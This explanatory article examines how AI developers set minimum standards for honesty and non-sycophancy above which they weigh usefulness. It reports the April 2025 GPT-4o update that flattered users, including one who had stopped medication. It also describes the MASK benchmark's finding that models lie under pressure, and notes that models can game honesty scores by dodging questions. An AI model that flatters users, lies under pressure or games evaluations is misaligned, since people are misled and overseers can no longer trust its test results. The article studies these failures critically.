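# Minimum standards with weighted tradeoffs above them in AI model releases

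## How a model update is approved, and why one went wrong in April 2025

A minimum standard, or floor, in an AI model release is the level of some behavior, such as honesty, that a model must reach before its developer makes it public. The developer does not release a model below the floor, however well it writes code or solves equations. Among models above the floor, the developer weighs safety and capability against each other. The main alternative is a weighted sum, which multiplies each quality by a weight and adds the results into a single score, so enough skill at mathematics can offset a good deal of flattery. Economists and moral philosophers debated both kinds of rule long before language models existed. The choice between them became a practical question for AI companies in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days.

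### From training to release

A large language model begins as a base model, which has learned to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem OpenAI published on 2 May, describes two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. A reward signal can track whether a response is correct, safe, liked by users, or consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

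Because there are several signals, their relative weights matter as much as the signals themselves. OpenAI's post-mortem gives no weights, so the numbers here are invented. If correctness counts for 0.8 and user approval for 0.2, a blunt answer that scores 0.9 on correctness and 0.4 on approval gets 0.80 in total. A flattering answer that scores 0.6 on correctness and 1.0 on approval gets 0.68, so training favors the blunt answer. With the same scores but both weights at 0.5, the totals become 0.65 for the blunt answer and 0.80 for the flattering one, and training favors flattery.

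Rewards can also produce behavior nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces later models' fondness for metaphors about goblins and gremlins to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to favor answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without either word. The habit then spread to conversations in which users had not chosen the personality. A developer therefore cannot predict a model's behavior from its list of rewards and has to examine the finished model.

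As of spring 2025, OpenAI staff tested model updates with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions run before any user sees the model. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to each candidate model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. For potentially frontier models, the company added tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and it had people attack the model to find weaknesses. Finally, the company ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small share of users the new version and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing version.

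### Honesty, accuracy and sycophancy

A test for one of these qualities can miss a failure in another, so the terms need keeping apart.

Accuracy is whether a model's answer to a plain question is true, and honesty is whether its statements match what it says is true when nobody is pressuring it. The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, so a model that answers 15% is inaccurate. If it also writes 15% in a report for a client who hopes for a lower figure, it is still wrong, but it is honest. A model that answers 11.4% to the plain question and then writes "below 5%" in a press statement, because the client wants good news, is accurate but dishonest.

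Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that a user mockingly asked ChatGPT about a "soggy cereal cafe" as a business, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. That reply contains no checkable factual error, but it would have been bad advice for someone who asked in earnest.

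Researchers have not settled on one definition. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) gives the common one, from Sharma and colleagues: a model aligns its response with a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are illogical or false. In many tests based on this definition, the tester lets the model answer, pushes back, and counts a change of answer as sycophancy. But a model that was unsure of its first answer may have some reason to change it, so the paper measures conformity against the model's uncertainty. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) replaces the requirement of factual error with three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response moves toward the cue, and independent judgment suffers as a result. Warmth or agreement alone does not qualify. This definition fits the cafe better, though its third condition takes more judgment to score than a changed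 answer.

Honesty can be tested more mechanically. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate lying from being wrong, which many earlier "honesty" tests failed to do. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that the listener accept it. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so the benchmark substitutes something observable, the answer a model gives consistently when it is under no pressure to deceive.

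Each test example has a proposition with a blank for a value, such as the poverty rate in 2020, and the true value.

1. The tester sends a pressure prompt, a realistic request in which a false statement would serve some other goal.
2. The tester asks about the same proposition neutrally, three times, and for yes-or-no propositions adds two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the example goes down as "no belief".
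3. A second language model, acting as judge, reads the responses and extracts the value each one gives for the blank.
4. A program compares the values. If the statement under pressure (S) differs from the belief (B), the example counts as a lie. Comparing B with the true value (T) gives accuracy separately.

The model's dishonesty rate is the share of examples where S ≠ B. The dataset has 1,000 public examples, and the researchers hold back another 500 to detect models that have adapted to the public ones. The prompts fall into six types. Some ask for fabricated statistics or disinformation, some have the model continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and some invite the model to stand by an earlier false statement. One type needs no belief questions because it puts the relevant facts in the model's instructions.

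The paper does not count evasions or examples with no belief as lies, so a model can keep its dishonesty rate low by dodging questions or by knowing very little. This complicates one of Ren and colleagues' main results, that accuracy rose with training compute across 27 models (a rank correlation of 87.3%) while honesty fell (−59.9%). The correlation with honesty weakened when they left out the no-belief examples, and it disappeared on a stricter measure that runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts any lie. The safer reading is that larger models know more but are not more honest.

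The automated judge is also imperfect, and its results matched the researchers' hand labels on only 86.4% of 150 examples. The benchmark covers only explicit falsehoods about verifiable facts. It leaves out deception by omission, and its designers deliberately avoided questions of opinion. It does not cover cases like the soggy cereal cafe. A developer could therefore hold its models to a very strict limit on lying and still release one that flatters users.

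### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, and OpenAI had already updated it several times since its launch in May 2024. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory (information from a user's past conversations), fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that these changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The invented example above describes the same kind of failure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes an experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so its exact contribution is uncertain.

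According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, engineers built many versions of the update and kept a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety evaluations. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses from one of these versions, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it.

These results were weaker evidence than they looked. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that agreeable answers come across as cooperative and kind, and so pass standard measures of helpfulness. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of evidence that had just gone into training, so it was not an independent check on the signal most likely to have caused the trouble. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter, and an A/B test that counts their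 ratings will then favor that model.

The people who talked to the model were less happy. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but adds that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that members of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By the newspaper's account, staff had identified the problem and were overruled, while OpenAI describes only a vague unease that nobody could act on with confidence.

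Either way, OpenAI chose favorable numbers over the doubts of a few experts. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained at once, some of them about problems much more serious than flattery. In one report collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT told the user it was proud of them. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI conceded in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. By its own count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

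The version OpenAI restored also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was GG, an update from late March, and that chief executive Sam Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go further back because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, and it accepted some sycophancy to do so.

Two facts about the review process explain most of this. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although its Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic. It did measure hallucination (confident invention of false information) and deception, but it used those measures, in its own words, "more to track overall progress" than to block a launch. OpenAI's minimum standards covered other harms. A candidate model could fail outright for giving too much help to a malicious user, but not for deceiving or flattering an ordinary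 one.

OpenAI could have tested the update for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public datasets that OpenAI could have used. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) instead emphasizes the decision to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI now says that decision was wrong. It is harder to fault without hindsight, since a company that dropped an update whenever a few testers disliked its tone would release very little. If OpenAI had required a minimum score on a sycophancy test, and the test was good enough to catch what the testers had noticed, it would not have had to choose between their impressions and the other results.

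### What OpenAI promised

In the same post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as "blocking concerns" in its safety review. It said it would block a launch based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good, and that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists truthfulness and sycophancy among the things the company assesses. Outsiders have had little way to check how these assessments affect launch decisions. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law found only high-level summaries of the fixes and no independent verification.

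OpenAI also did not specify in its promise what rate of deception or sycophancy would block a launch. Some rate above zero has to be acceptable, because every model that Ren and colleagues tested lied on some of their examples, and a ban on any dishonesty would have kept all of them off the market. Georgetown Law lists the performance threshold for deployment among the questions that remained open. OpenAI later withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", but the company's statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* included no figure for the bar.

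## The rule defined: a floor, weights above it, and a fallback

Under a floor-and-weights rule, a developer decides in advance how it will choose which model to release. It sets a minimum, or floor, for each behavior and rejects every candidate that falls below any floor. It then releases the remaining candidate with the highest weighted score, or keeps the current model if no candidate remains. A promise to block dishonest or sycophantic models leaves open where the floors are, how to rank the models that meet them, and what to do if none does.

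To put this as a formula, suppose the developer scores each candidate model m from 0 to 100 for honesty H(m), non-sycophancy S(m) and usefulness U(m), with higher scores better. Let h and s be the floors for honesty and non-sycophancy, and let p, q and r be positive weights that add up to 1. The developer chooses the m that will

> maximize p·H(m) + q·S(m) + r·U(m)
>
> subject to H(m) ≥ h and S(m) ≥ s.

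Honesty and non-sycophancy each have a floor and a weight, while usefulness has only a weight. If the honesty score H is 100 minus the percentage dishonesty rate, a floor of 85 permits a dishonesty rate of at most 15%.

A developer can also measure a behavior without letting the result block a release, as OpenAI did with deception in early 2025. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a release procedure for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, assigns each measure one of three modes: observe, review or block. A floor always works in "block" mode. Any failure on a fixed list of critical failures, which includes leaked personal data, blocks a release even if someone has set the measure to "observe" by mistake.

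### Five models

In a hypothetical case, the floors are 85 for honesty and 90 for non-sycophancy, and the weights are 0.2 for honesty, 0.2 for non-sycophancy and 0.6 for usefulness.

| Model | Honesty | Non-sycophancy | Usefulness | Weighted score | Meets both floors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 88 | 93 | 70 | 78.2 | Yes |
| A | 90 | 95 | 72 | 80.2 | Yes |
| B | 86 | 91 | 80 | 83.4 | Yes |
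| C | 82 | 92 | 90 | 88.8 | No, fails honesty |
| D | 95 | 97 | 66 | 78.0 | Yes |

C wins on the weighted sum alone, although it is the least honest of the five models. It scores 10 points higher than B on usefulness, which adds 6 points to its weighted score, and 4 points lower on honesty, which subtracts only 0.8. The floor-and-weights rule rejects C and picks B, which has the highest weighted score among the models that pass.

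Lexical priority for honesty picks D, even though D is less useful than the current model, because usefulness matters only when two models tie exactly on honesty. It would still pick D if D's usefulness were 20. The floor-and-weights rule also puts honesty first, but only up to a score of 85. Above that, an extra point of honesty counts a third as much as an extra point of usefulness.

The rule permits updates that make some behaviors worse. It selects B, which is less honest than the current model (86 against 88) and more sycophantic (91 against 93, where a higher score means less sycophancy), over A, which is better than the current model on all three measures. Over several releases, honesty could drift down to 85. A developer that objects to this can tie its floors to the current model's scores, which would exclude B and select A.

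The developer still needs weights, but they don't have to be exact. If honesty and non-sycophancy have equal weights, B scores highest whenever usefulness gets more than about 35% of the total weight, and D scores highest below that. Two people who give usefulness 40% and 90% of the weight can therefore agree on B if they agree on the floors.

### What the floor costs and when nothing passes

The honesty floor lowers the chosen model's weighted score by 5.4 points, the difference between C and B. The non-sycophancy floor doesn't lower it, because every model scores at least 91 on non-sycophancy. These figures use the developer's weights, and the loss from the honesty floor would be smaller if honesty had more weight.

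The loss from a floor also depends on which candidates exist. Raising the honesty floor from 85 to 86 loses nothing, since B still passes. At 87 the choice moves to A, which loses a further 3.2 points, and at 91 only D is left. Where options vary smoothly, the loss can be expressed as a rate. Miettinen's survey of optimization methods explains that each limit has a Kuhn-Tucker multiplier, which under certain conditions equals the amount of the main objective that the decision maker gives up for each unit by which the limit tightens. The multiplier is zero for a limit with room to spare, like the non-sycophancy floor here. With five separate models, the loss changes in a few steps rather than at a smooth rate.

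Suppose C is the only candidate. It misses the honesty floor by 3 points, so the developer keeps the current model and gives up 10.6 points of weighted score until it has an acceptable candidate. The rule is hardest to follow in this case because the developer has a finished model that it expects users to find much more useful. Without a fallback agreed in advance, people who want to release C can argue that the developer has to release something.

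Optimization researchers call this problem infeasibility. *A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019) lists it among the drawbacks of using floors, which the paper calls "least acceptable levels". *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025), on scheduling power plants, warns that badly chosen limits can leave no solution. A company still has to run some model, even when none meets the floors. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a release procedure for applications built on language models, sets a minimum safety pass rate of 95% and includes a rollback for failures.

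The simplest way to build in the fallback is to count the current model as one of the candidates. If C is the only new model, the developer then automatically keeps the current one. The same happens if D is the only new model, because D passes both floors but scores 78.0, slightly below the current model's 78.2.

The fallback does not help when the current model also fails. With an honesty floor of 89, neither C nor the current model would pass, so the developer would need a further instruction, such as restoring an older version or keeping the current one for a limited time. OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2025, when the version it restored was also sycophantic.

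The rule must also cover missing scores, or a developer could satisfy any floor by not running the test. OpenAI's April update, for example, would have had no score for sycophancy. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, missing evidence never counts as a pass. The system either reports that it cannot evaluate the release or sends the release to a person for review.

### Why a floor is not just a large weight

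A skeptic might say that a floor is a roundabout way of caring a lot about honesty, and that a large enough weight would do the same job. A small example shows why it would not. Suppose a developer has three models and looks only at honesty and usefulness: X scores (95, 60), Y scores (86, 68) and Z scores (70, 90). Let w be the weight on honesty and 1 − w the weight on usefulness. The weighted scores are

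- X: 60 + 35w
- Y: 68 + 18w
- Z: 90 − 20w

Here w is the weight on honesty. Y beats X only if w is below 8/17 (about 0.47), and it beats Z only if w is above 22/38 (about 0.58). No weight meets both conditions, so Y never has the highest weighted sum. As the developer raises w, the choice switches from Z to X at about 0.55. A floor of 80 removes Z, and Y then wins if w is below 8/17.

No choice of weights gives Y the highest score, because Y lies slightly below the straight line from X to Z on a graph of usefulness against honesty. At Y's honesty of 86, that line is at a usefulness of 70.8, and Y has only 68. Models with equal weighted scores also lie on a straight line, and whatever its slope, the highest such line that touches any of the three models touches X or Z and misses Y. The developer could match Y's honesty on average, with an average usefulness of 70.8, by giving X to 64% of users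 and Z to the other 36%. But then more than a third of users would get a model with an honesty score of 70, which the floor exists to prevent.

Y is still a reasonable choice, because neither of the other models beats it on both measures. Optimization researchers call an option "nondominated" when no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on one. They call a nondominated option "unsupported" if no weighted sum selects it, as with Y. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a study of software for exploring such tradeoffs, notes that weighted sums generally find only supported options. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) shows that if the best available options form a curve that bends inward, weighted sums tend to pick the extremes, and even equal weights do not reach the middle.

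The five-model example has the same property. B beats C only if 4p > q + 10r, which requires p to be more than 2.5 times r. B beats D only if 14r > 9p + 6q, which requires p to be less than about 1.6 times r. Both can't be true, so B cannot win under any positive weights. If the developer kept moving weight from usefulness to the two safety measures in equal amounts, it would choose C, the least honest model, until usefulness had only about 27% of the weight, and then switch directly to D, the most honest.

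Developers rarely publish scores for models they did not release, so how often real candidates look like this is unknown. A theorem in Miettinen's survey supports the skeptic when the options form a curve that bends outward, because every choice made with limits can then also be reached with some set of weights. But the developer can find those weights only after it has seen the options, and the weights change whenever the options do. If B and C were the only candidates, the developer could choose weights that narrowly favored B, but a slightly more useful version of C would then win, while the floor of 85 would give the same answer in both cases.

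*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for safety controls on generative AI, compares the two approaches on a small scale. One ranking first excludes models that comply with harmful requests more often than a declared ceiling allows, then orders the rest by the average of two other measures, one of them usefulness on harmless requests. The other uses weights, which the researchers drew at random 100,000 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first in 60.1% of the draws and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 39.9%. When the researchers kept only the draws that put at least 40% of the weight on safe handling of unsafe requests, these shares changed by about 0.05 percentage points. The scores were incomplete, so the result is weak evidence about which model is better, but it does show that requiring a heavy weight on safety can leave a decision almost unchanged.

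### The epsilon-constraint method

The technique of turning some goals into limits is much older than language models. In the epsilon-constraint method, the decision maker picks one objective to optimize and sets a limit, ε, on each of the others. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) credits the method to Haimes and colleagues in 1971. *A Multi-objective Perspective on the Cable-Trench Problem* (2023) notes that varying the limits can reach options that weighted sums miss, including unsupported ones in problems with discrete options.

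Machine-learning engineers use a simple version of this rule. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) compares three classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 92% and 95%, which take 80, 95 and 1,500 milliseconds to run. Ng finds it unnatural to combine the two measures in a formula such as accuracy minus half the running time. That formula would select the 90% classifier, because it subtracts 7.5 percentage points for the 92% classifier's extra 15 milliseconds. Ng instead accepts any classifier that runs within 100 milliseconds and picks the most accurate of these, which is the 92% classifier. He calls running time a "satisficing" metric, although in the economic theory that the term comes from, the chooser typically stops at the first acceptable option.

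The floor-and-weights rule differs from the basic method only in that it optimizes a weighted sum of objectives instead of a single one. Because the basic method optimizes one objective, it can return an option that is needlessly bad on another. If two models both scored 80 for usefulness, and one scored 86 for honesty and the other 90, a rule that maximized usefulness above an honesty floor of 85 would rank them equally. Giving honesty some weight would select the model that scored 90. Miettinen describes a method published by Corley in 1980 that combines a weighted sum with limits in this way. Its central result also applies to model releases. If all the weights are positive, the rule never selects a model when another candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, because that candidate would also pass the floors and would have a higher weighted score.

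Companies also use rules of this general kind to make product decisions. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe one at Spotify. A team that hopes to increase music listening might name podcast listening as a "guardrail". The team would then recommend a release only if the test showed that music listening rose and that podcast listening did not fall by more than a set tolerance. Schultzberg and colleagues contrast this with a single overall criterion, often a linear combination of measures, which trades the outcomes off against each other. Their guardrails limit the loss relative to the existing product, whereas a floor of 85 is a fixed level.

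Limits are easier to explain than weights. Ceyhan observes that weights are hard to interpret when the measures have different scales and units, and that target levels are often easier. Someone who has never seen the other scores can understand "the model may lie on at most 15% of these questions" but not "honesty has a weight of 0.2". Limits can still be hard to choose. Emmerich and Deutz note that picking a sensible range is difficult without knowing what is achievable, and Miettinen regards limits and weights fixed in advance as equally ad hoc.

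### The discontinuity objection

A floor treats two nearly identical models very differently if they fall on either side of it. Suppose the developer retrains C until its honesty reaches 84.9, with its other scores unchanged. C's weighted score is 89.38, but it fails the floor, so the developer releases B, whose weighted score is 83.4. If C's honesty were 85.0, it would pass and win with 89.40. The extra tenth of a point of honesty adds only 0.02 to C's weighted score, but it raises the released model's weighted score by 6 points. There is no sudden change in lying between 84.9 and 85.0, and a difference that small is usually within sampling error.

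Both a floor and a weighted sum have a cutoff where the choice switches from one model to another, but a mistake near the cutoff can matter more with a floor. A floor can switch the choice between two models whose scores are far apart. A weighted sum switches only where the scores are nearly equal, so choosing the wrong model there makes little difference by the developer's own standards.

A better reply is to make the weight on honesty rise steeply near the floor. Ng suggests something similar for a cat-picture app whose most accurate classifier occasionally lets through pornographic images. He would change the metric to penalize those images heavily. In the five-model example, the developer could remove the sudden jump by dropping the honesty floor and subtracting k points from the weighted score for every point of honesty below 85. With k = 2, the original C loses 6 points and falls to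 82.8, so B wins. The retrained C, with an honesty score of 84.9, loses only 0.2 points and wins easily. Because this score is no longer a plain weighted sum, it can also select options like Y in the earlier example.

In exchange, the developer gives up the guarantee. If C's usefulness rose from 90 to 92, its score after the penalty would be 84.0, and the developer would release a model with an honesty score of 82. A higher k only raises the usefulness needed. The developer could set k so high, say at 1,000, that no gain could compensate, but then a model with an honesty score of 84.9 would lose 100 points and the jump would be back. Emmerich and Deutz describe a similar practice in evolutionary optimization, where penalties grow with the size of the violation but typically still rank every option that violates the limits behind every option that meets them.

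The developer also loses the fallback. A penalty lowers a model's score but never rules the model out, so some candidate always ranks first. If C were the only new model, it would beat the current one by 82.8 to 78.2 with k = 2, and the developer would release it. The policy would also be harder for outsiders to check. They need only one test result to catch a developer breaking a floor of 85, but they need every score, every weight and the scores of the rejected models to catch it misapplying a penalty.

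A developer can combine the two by keeping the floor at 85 and adding a penalty just above it, for example 2 points for every point of honesty below 88. B then drops to 79.4, and A wins with 80.2. If the retrained C scores 84.9 on honesty, it fails and the developer releases A. If it scores 85.0, it wins with 83.4 after the penalty. The jump at the floor shrinks from 6 points to 3.2. A model with an honesty score of 82 still can't be released, however useful it is.

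## Satisficing: choosing what is good enough

Ng calls a measure "satisficing" if it only has to meet a limit. The economist Herbert Simon used the word for a way of choosing that suits people who can't examine every option. They set a minimum, called an aspiration level, look at options one at a time, and take the first that meets it. The floor-and-weights rule also sets minimums, but the developer then compares all the models that meet them and picks the best.

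Whether such a rule counts as satisficing depends on which of three claims the word is used for. The first is that stopping at a good enough option saves the effort of looking further. The second is that people actually choose this way. The third is that choosing a good enough option is morally permissible even when a better one would take no extra effort. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the third.

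### Simon's chooser

Economists traditionally assumed that people know their options, can rank every outcome and can calculate which option is best. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) instead assumes that people have limited knowledge and computing ability. Researchers now call this approach bounded rationality, and *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) describes it as a popular topic in several disciplines.

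Simon's main simplification is to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A person selling a house might set the boundary at $15,000. One objection is that offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would then count as equally good. Simon replies that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to answer the $16,000 offer without knowing whether a better one will come. He adds that two categories may be a close enough approximation if each extra dollar matters less to the seller than the last. Neither reply justifies taking $16,000 when both offers are available.

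Looking for a good enough option can take far less searching than looking for the best one. From a position in the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of eight moves by each player. In each of two positions, Simon looked for a clearly winning line instead of the best one and had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

Simon extends the idea to choices with several components, such as a job's salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. The chooser sets a minimum kᵢ for each component and accepts an option only if its value Vᵢ is at least kᵢ for every i. Floors on honesty and non-sycophancy have the same form. The floor-and-weights rule differs from Simon's in that it sets no minimum for usefulness and needs weights for comparing components, which Simon argues choosers generally lack.

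In the five-model example, suppose a developer follows Simon's procedure with minimums of 85 for honesty, 90 for non-sycophancy and 71 for usefulness. It plans to test the new models in the order C, A, B, D. C fails on honesty and A passes, so the developer releases A. Not testing B and D saves two rounds of testing, but A's weighted score is 3.2 points lower than B's. If the developer had tested B before A, it would have released B. If the minimum for usefulness were 70, the current model would already be satisfactory and the developer would have no reason to test any of the new ones.

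Simon's procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. If the chooser finds none, the aspiration level may fall, or the chooser may search more widely. Simon expects more persistent choosers to rely more on the wider search. Under the floor-and-weights rule, a developer whose candidates all fall below the floor can build more, but it keeps using the current model in the meantime and does not change the floor.

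### Deciding when to stop looking

In an appendix, Simon shows that a chooser can also set a minimum by maximizing. A seller picks an acceptance price each day, takes the highest offer above it, and otherwise waits until the next day. The best acceptance price is what the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offers and choosing well afterwards.

For example, suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $14,000 or $18,000, and a dealer will pay $12,000 on the third day. On the second day, a seller who refuses will get $12,000, so the seller should accept $14,000 or $18,000. The average result from the second day onward is therefore (12,000 + 14,000 + 18,000) ÷ 3, or about $14,667. This is the least the seller should accept on the first day, so the seller should refuse $14,000 then, even though it is worth accepting on the second day.

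This calculation requires almost complete knowledge of the chances of future offers. Simon describes a more ordinary seller who starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in, and adjusts the price until an offer is acceptable. A developer is in a similar position because it doesn't know how good its next model will be before training it.

The seller in the appendix is also Simon's closest example of the floor-and-weights rule, because when several offers above the acceptance price arrive on the same day, the seller takes the highest. Simon makes a related distinction between feasible production plans, which stay within given limits such as the available workers and steel, and the optimal plan, which is the feasible one with the highest payoff. Under the floor-and-weights rule, a model is feasible if it meets every floor, and the optimal model is the feasible one with the highest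 weighted score.

The floor-and-weights rule therefore maximizes over the models the developer has already tested. If the developer satisfices in Simon's sense, it does so earlier, when it decides to stop training and testing new candidates. Stopping can be sensible because each further candidate takes money and time. But once the developer has scores for A and B, it saves no money or time by releasing A instead of B.

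Simon's 1956 claim that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize" is descriptive and has less bearing on the rule. The evidence in his 1955 paper is informal. He gave students and friends a problem whose payoff depended on a very uncertain event, and they tried to invent safer options instead of choosing among those he offered. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon called the descriptive theory of decision making weak and backward, and noted that prominent economists, including Milton Friedman, had placed it outside economics. Even strong evidence that companies release the first acceptable model would not show that they should. OpenAI doesn't seem to have released the first acceptable version of its April 2025 update, since it picked from many versions.

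### Is it wrong to refuse a free improvement?

In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote defended a satisficing form of consequentialism, the moral view that acts are right or wrong according to their outcomes. Consequentialism usually requires the best available outcome, which means that almost everyone does wrong almost all the time. The satisficing form requires only an outcome that is good enough. Slote went further than many later defenders and held that it can be rational to choose a worse option even when doing so gains nothing.

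Turri's encyclopedia entry *Satisficing* gives a more moderate case. Donating 50% to relief is better than donating 5%, but common sense does not require it. Turri concludes that commonsense morality is committed to satisficing. But the donor has to pay for the improvement, so the example supports a limit on how much sacrifice morality can require. It doesn't show that anyone may refuse an improvement that requires no sacrifice.

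Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, presses this point. He formulates several versions of the view and argues that all of them permit a person to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a machine is about to free ten trapped miners, and its operator can press a button that will stop it after the seventh. Pressing the button benefits nobody. The argument then runs:

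1. An act is permissible if its outcome is at least as good as some fixed level.
2. Saving seven miners reaches that level.
3. The operator may therefore press the button.
4. But it is wrong to stop the rescue of three people for no reason.
5. So the principle in step 1 is false.

Requiring ten rescues would fix this case but not one with eleven miners. Always requiring the best available outcome would fix every case, but that would be ordinary maximizing.

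A defender can reject step 4, as Slote's stronger view suggests, but few people will accept that the operator does nothing wrong. Changing step 1 is more promising. Some versions make the requirement depend on how much the person would have to sacrifice, though Bradley argues that these fail too. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Satisficing by Effort* (2011), accepts Bradley's objection to a fixed level of good and instead limits the effort that morality can demand. Up to that limit, a person must do as much good as possible. The operator has to let the machine run, because that takes no effort, while the donor may be allowed to stop well short of 50%. It is hard to say how much effort is enough, and most of Chappell's theory depends on that limit.

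An effort limit suits model releases fairly well. A developer could satisfice on search effort by setting a budget for training and testing, then maximize by releasing the best model it has found when the budget runs out.

### The objection applied to the rule

Bradley's objection applies to a release rule that gives honesty no weight above the floor. Adding a weight on honesty would not change the choice in the five-model example, because B is the most useful model that passes and would win either way. The weight matters when candidates are close on usefulness.

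Suppose models E and F both score 92 for non-sycophancy. E scores 86 for honesty and 80.1 for usefulness, while F scores 96 for honesty and 80.0 for usefulness. If honesty has a floor of 85 and no weight above it, E ranks higher, and the developer gives up ten points of honesty for a tenth of a point of usefulness. This is worse in one respect than the case of the miners, because the principle there only allowed the operator to press the button, while this rule requires the developer to release E.

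With the original weights of 0.2 for honesty and 0.6 for usefulness, F wins by 1.94 points. F gains 2 points from honesty and loses 0.06 from usefulness.

A developer could try to avoid the objection without giving honesty a weight, by using it only to break ties. If E and F were equally useful, the developer would then choose F, and so would never refuse a gain in honesty that didn't reduce usefulness. But a lead of a tenth of a point in usefulness is enough for E to win. A large enough weight on honesty would also secure gains that slightly reduce usefulness. If that weight were only 0.001 and usefulness kept its weight of 0.6, F's extra honesty would add 0.01 to its score, less than the 0.06 from E's extra usefulness, and E would win again.

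Positive weights protect only against bad choices among the models being compared. A developer could discard F before the final ranking and then release E without breaking the rule, much as the operator stops the machine before it reaches the last three miners. To prevent this, the rule has to define the candidates, for example as every model that has completed the required tests.

### When gains above the floor can be ignored

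Simon's second reply to the house-price objection suggests one defense of a zero weight. If extra honesty were worth very little above 85, treating every passing model alike would be a reasonable approximation. But it is hard to believe that extra honesty is worth so little. If test results carried over to use, raising honesty from 85 to 95 would reduce lies from 150 to 50 in every thousand requests of the kind tested, and the last fifty lies prevented could have done as much damage as the first fifty.

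The case for satisficing is stronger when a higher score no longer means better behavior. On the MASK benchmark, a model can improve its score by dodging questions. Suppose a developer retrains a model and raises its honesty score from 92 to 96 in this way, while its usefulness falls from 80 to 79. With a weight of 0.2 on honesty and 0.6 on usefulness, the retrained model gains 0.8 points and loses 0.6, so it ranks above the original even though it is less useful and no more honest.

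Sycophancy tests based on pushback can have the same problem, because a model can get a perfect score by never admitting a mistake.

In cases like these, the developer can cap the score. If honesty earned no credit above 92, the original model would win by 0.6 points. The developer should base the cap on evidence about where the measure fails, such as by reading the highest-scoring answers, because Bradley's objection applies again to any real gains above a cap that is too low. If the developer can replace the test or set a maximum rate of evasion, that would be better, since models could still get credit for real improvements in honesty.

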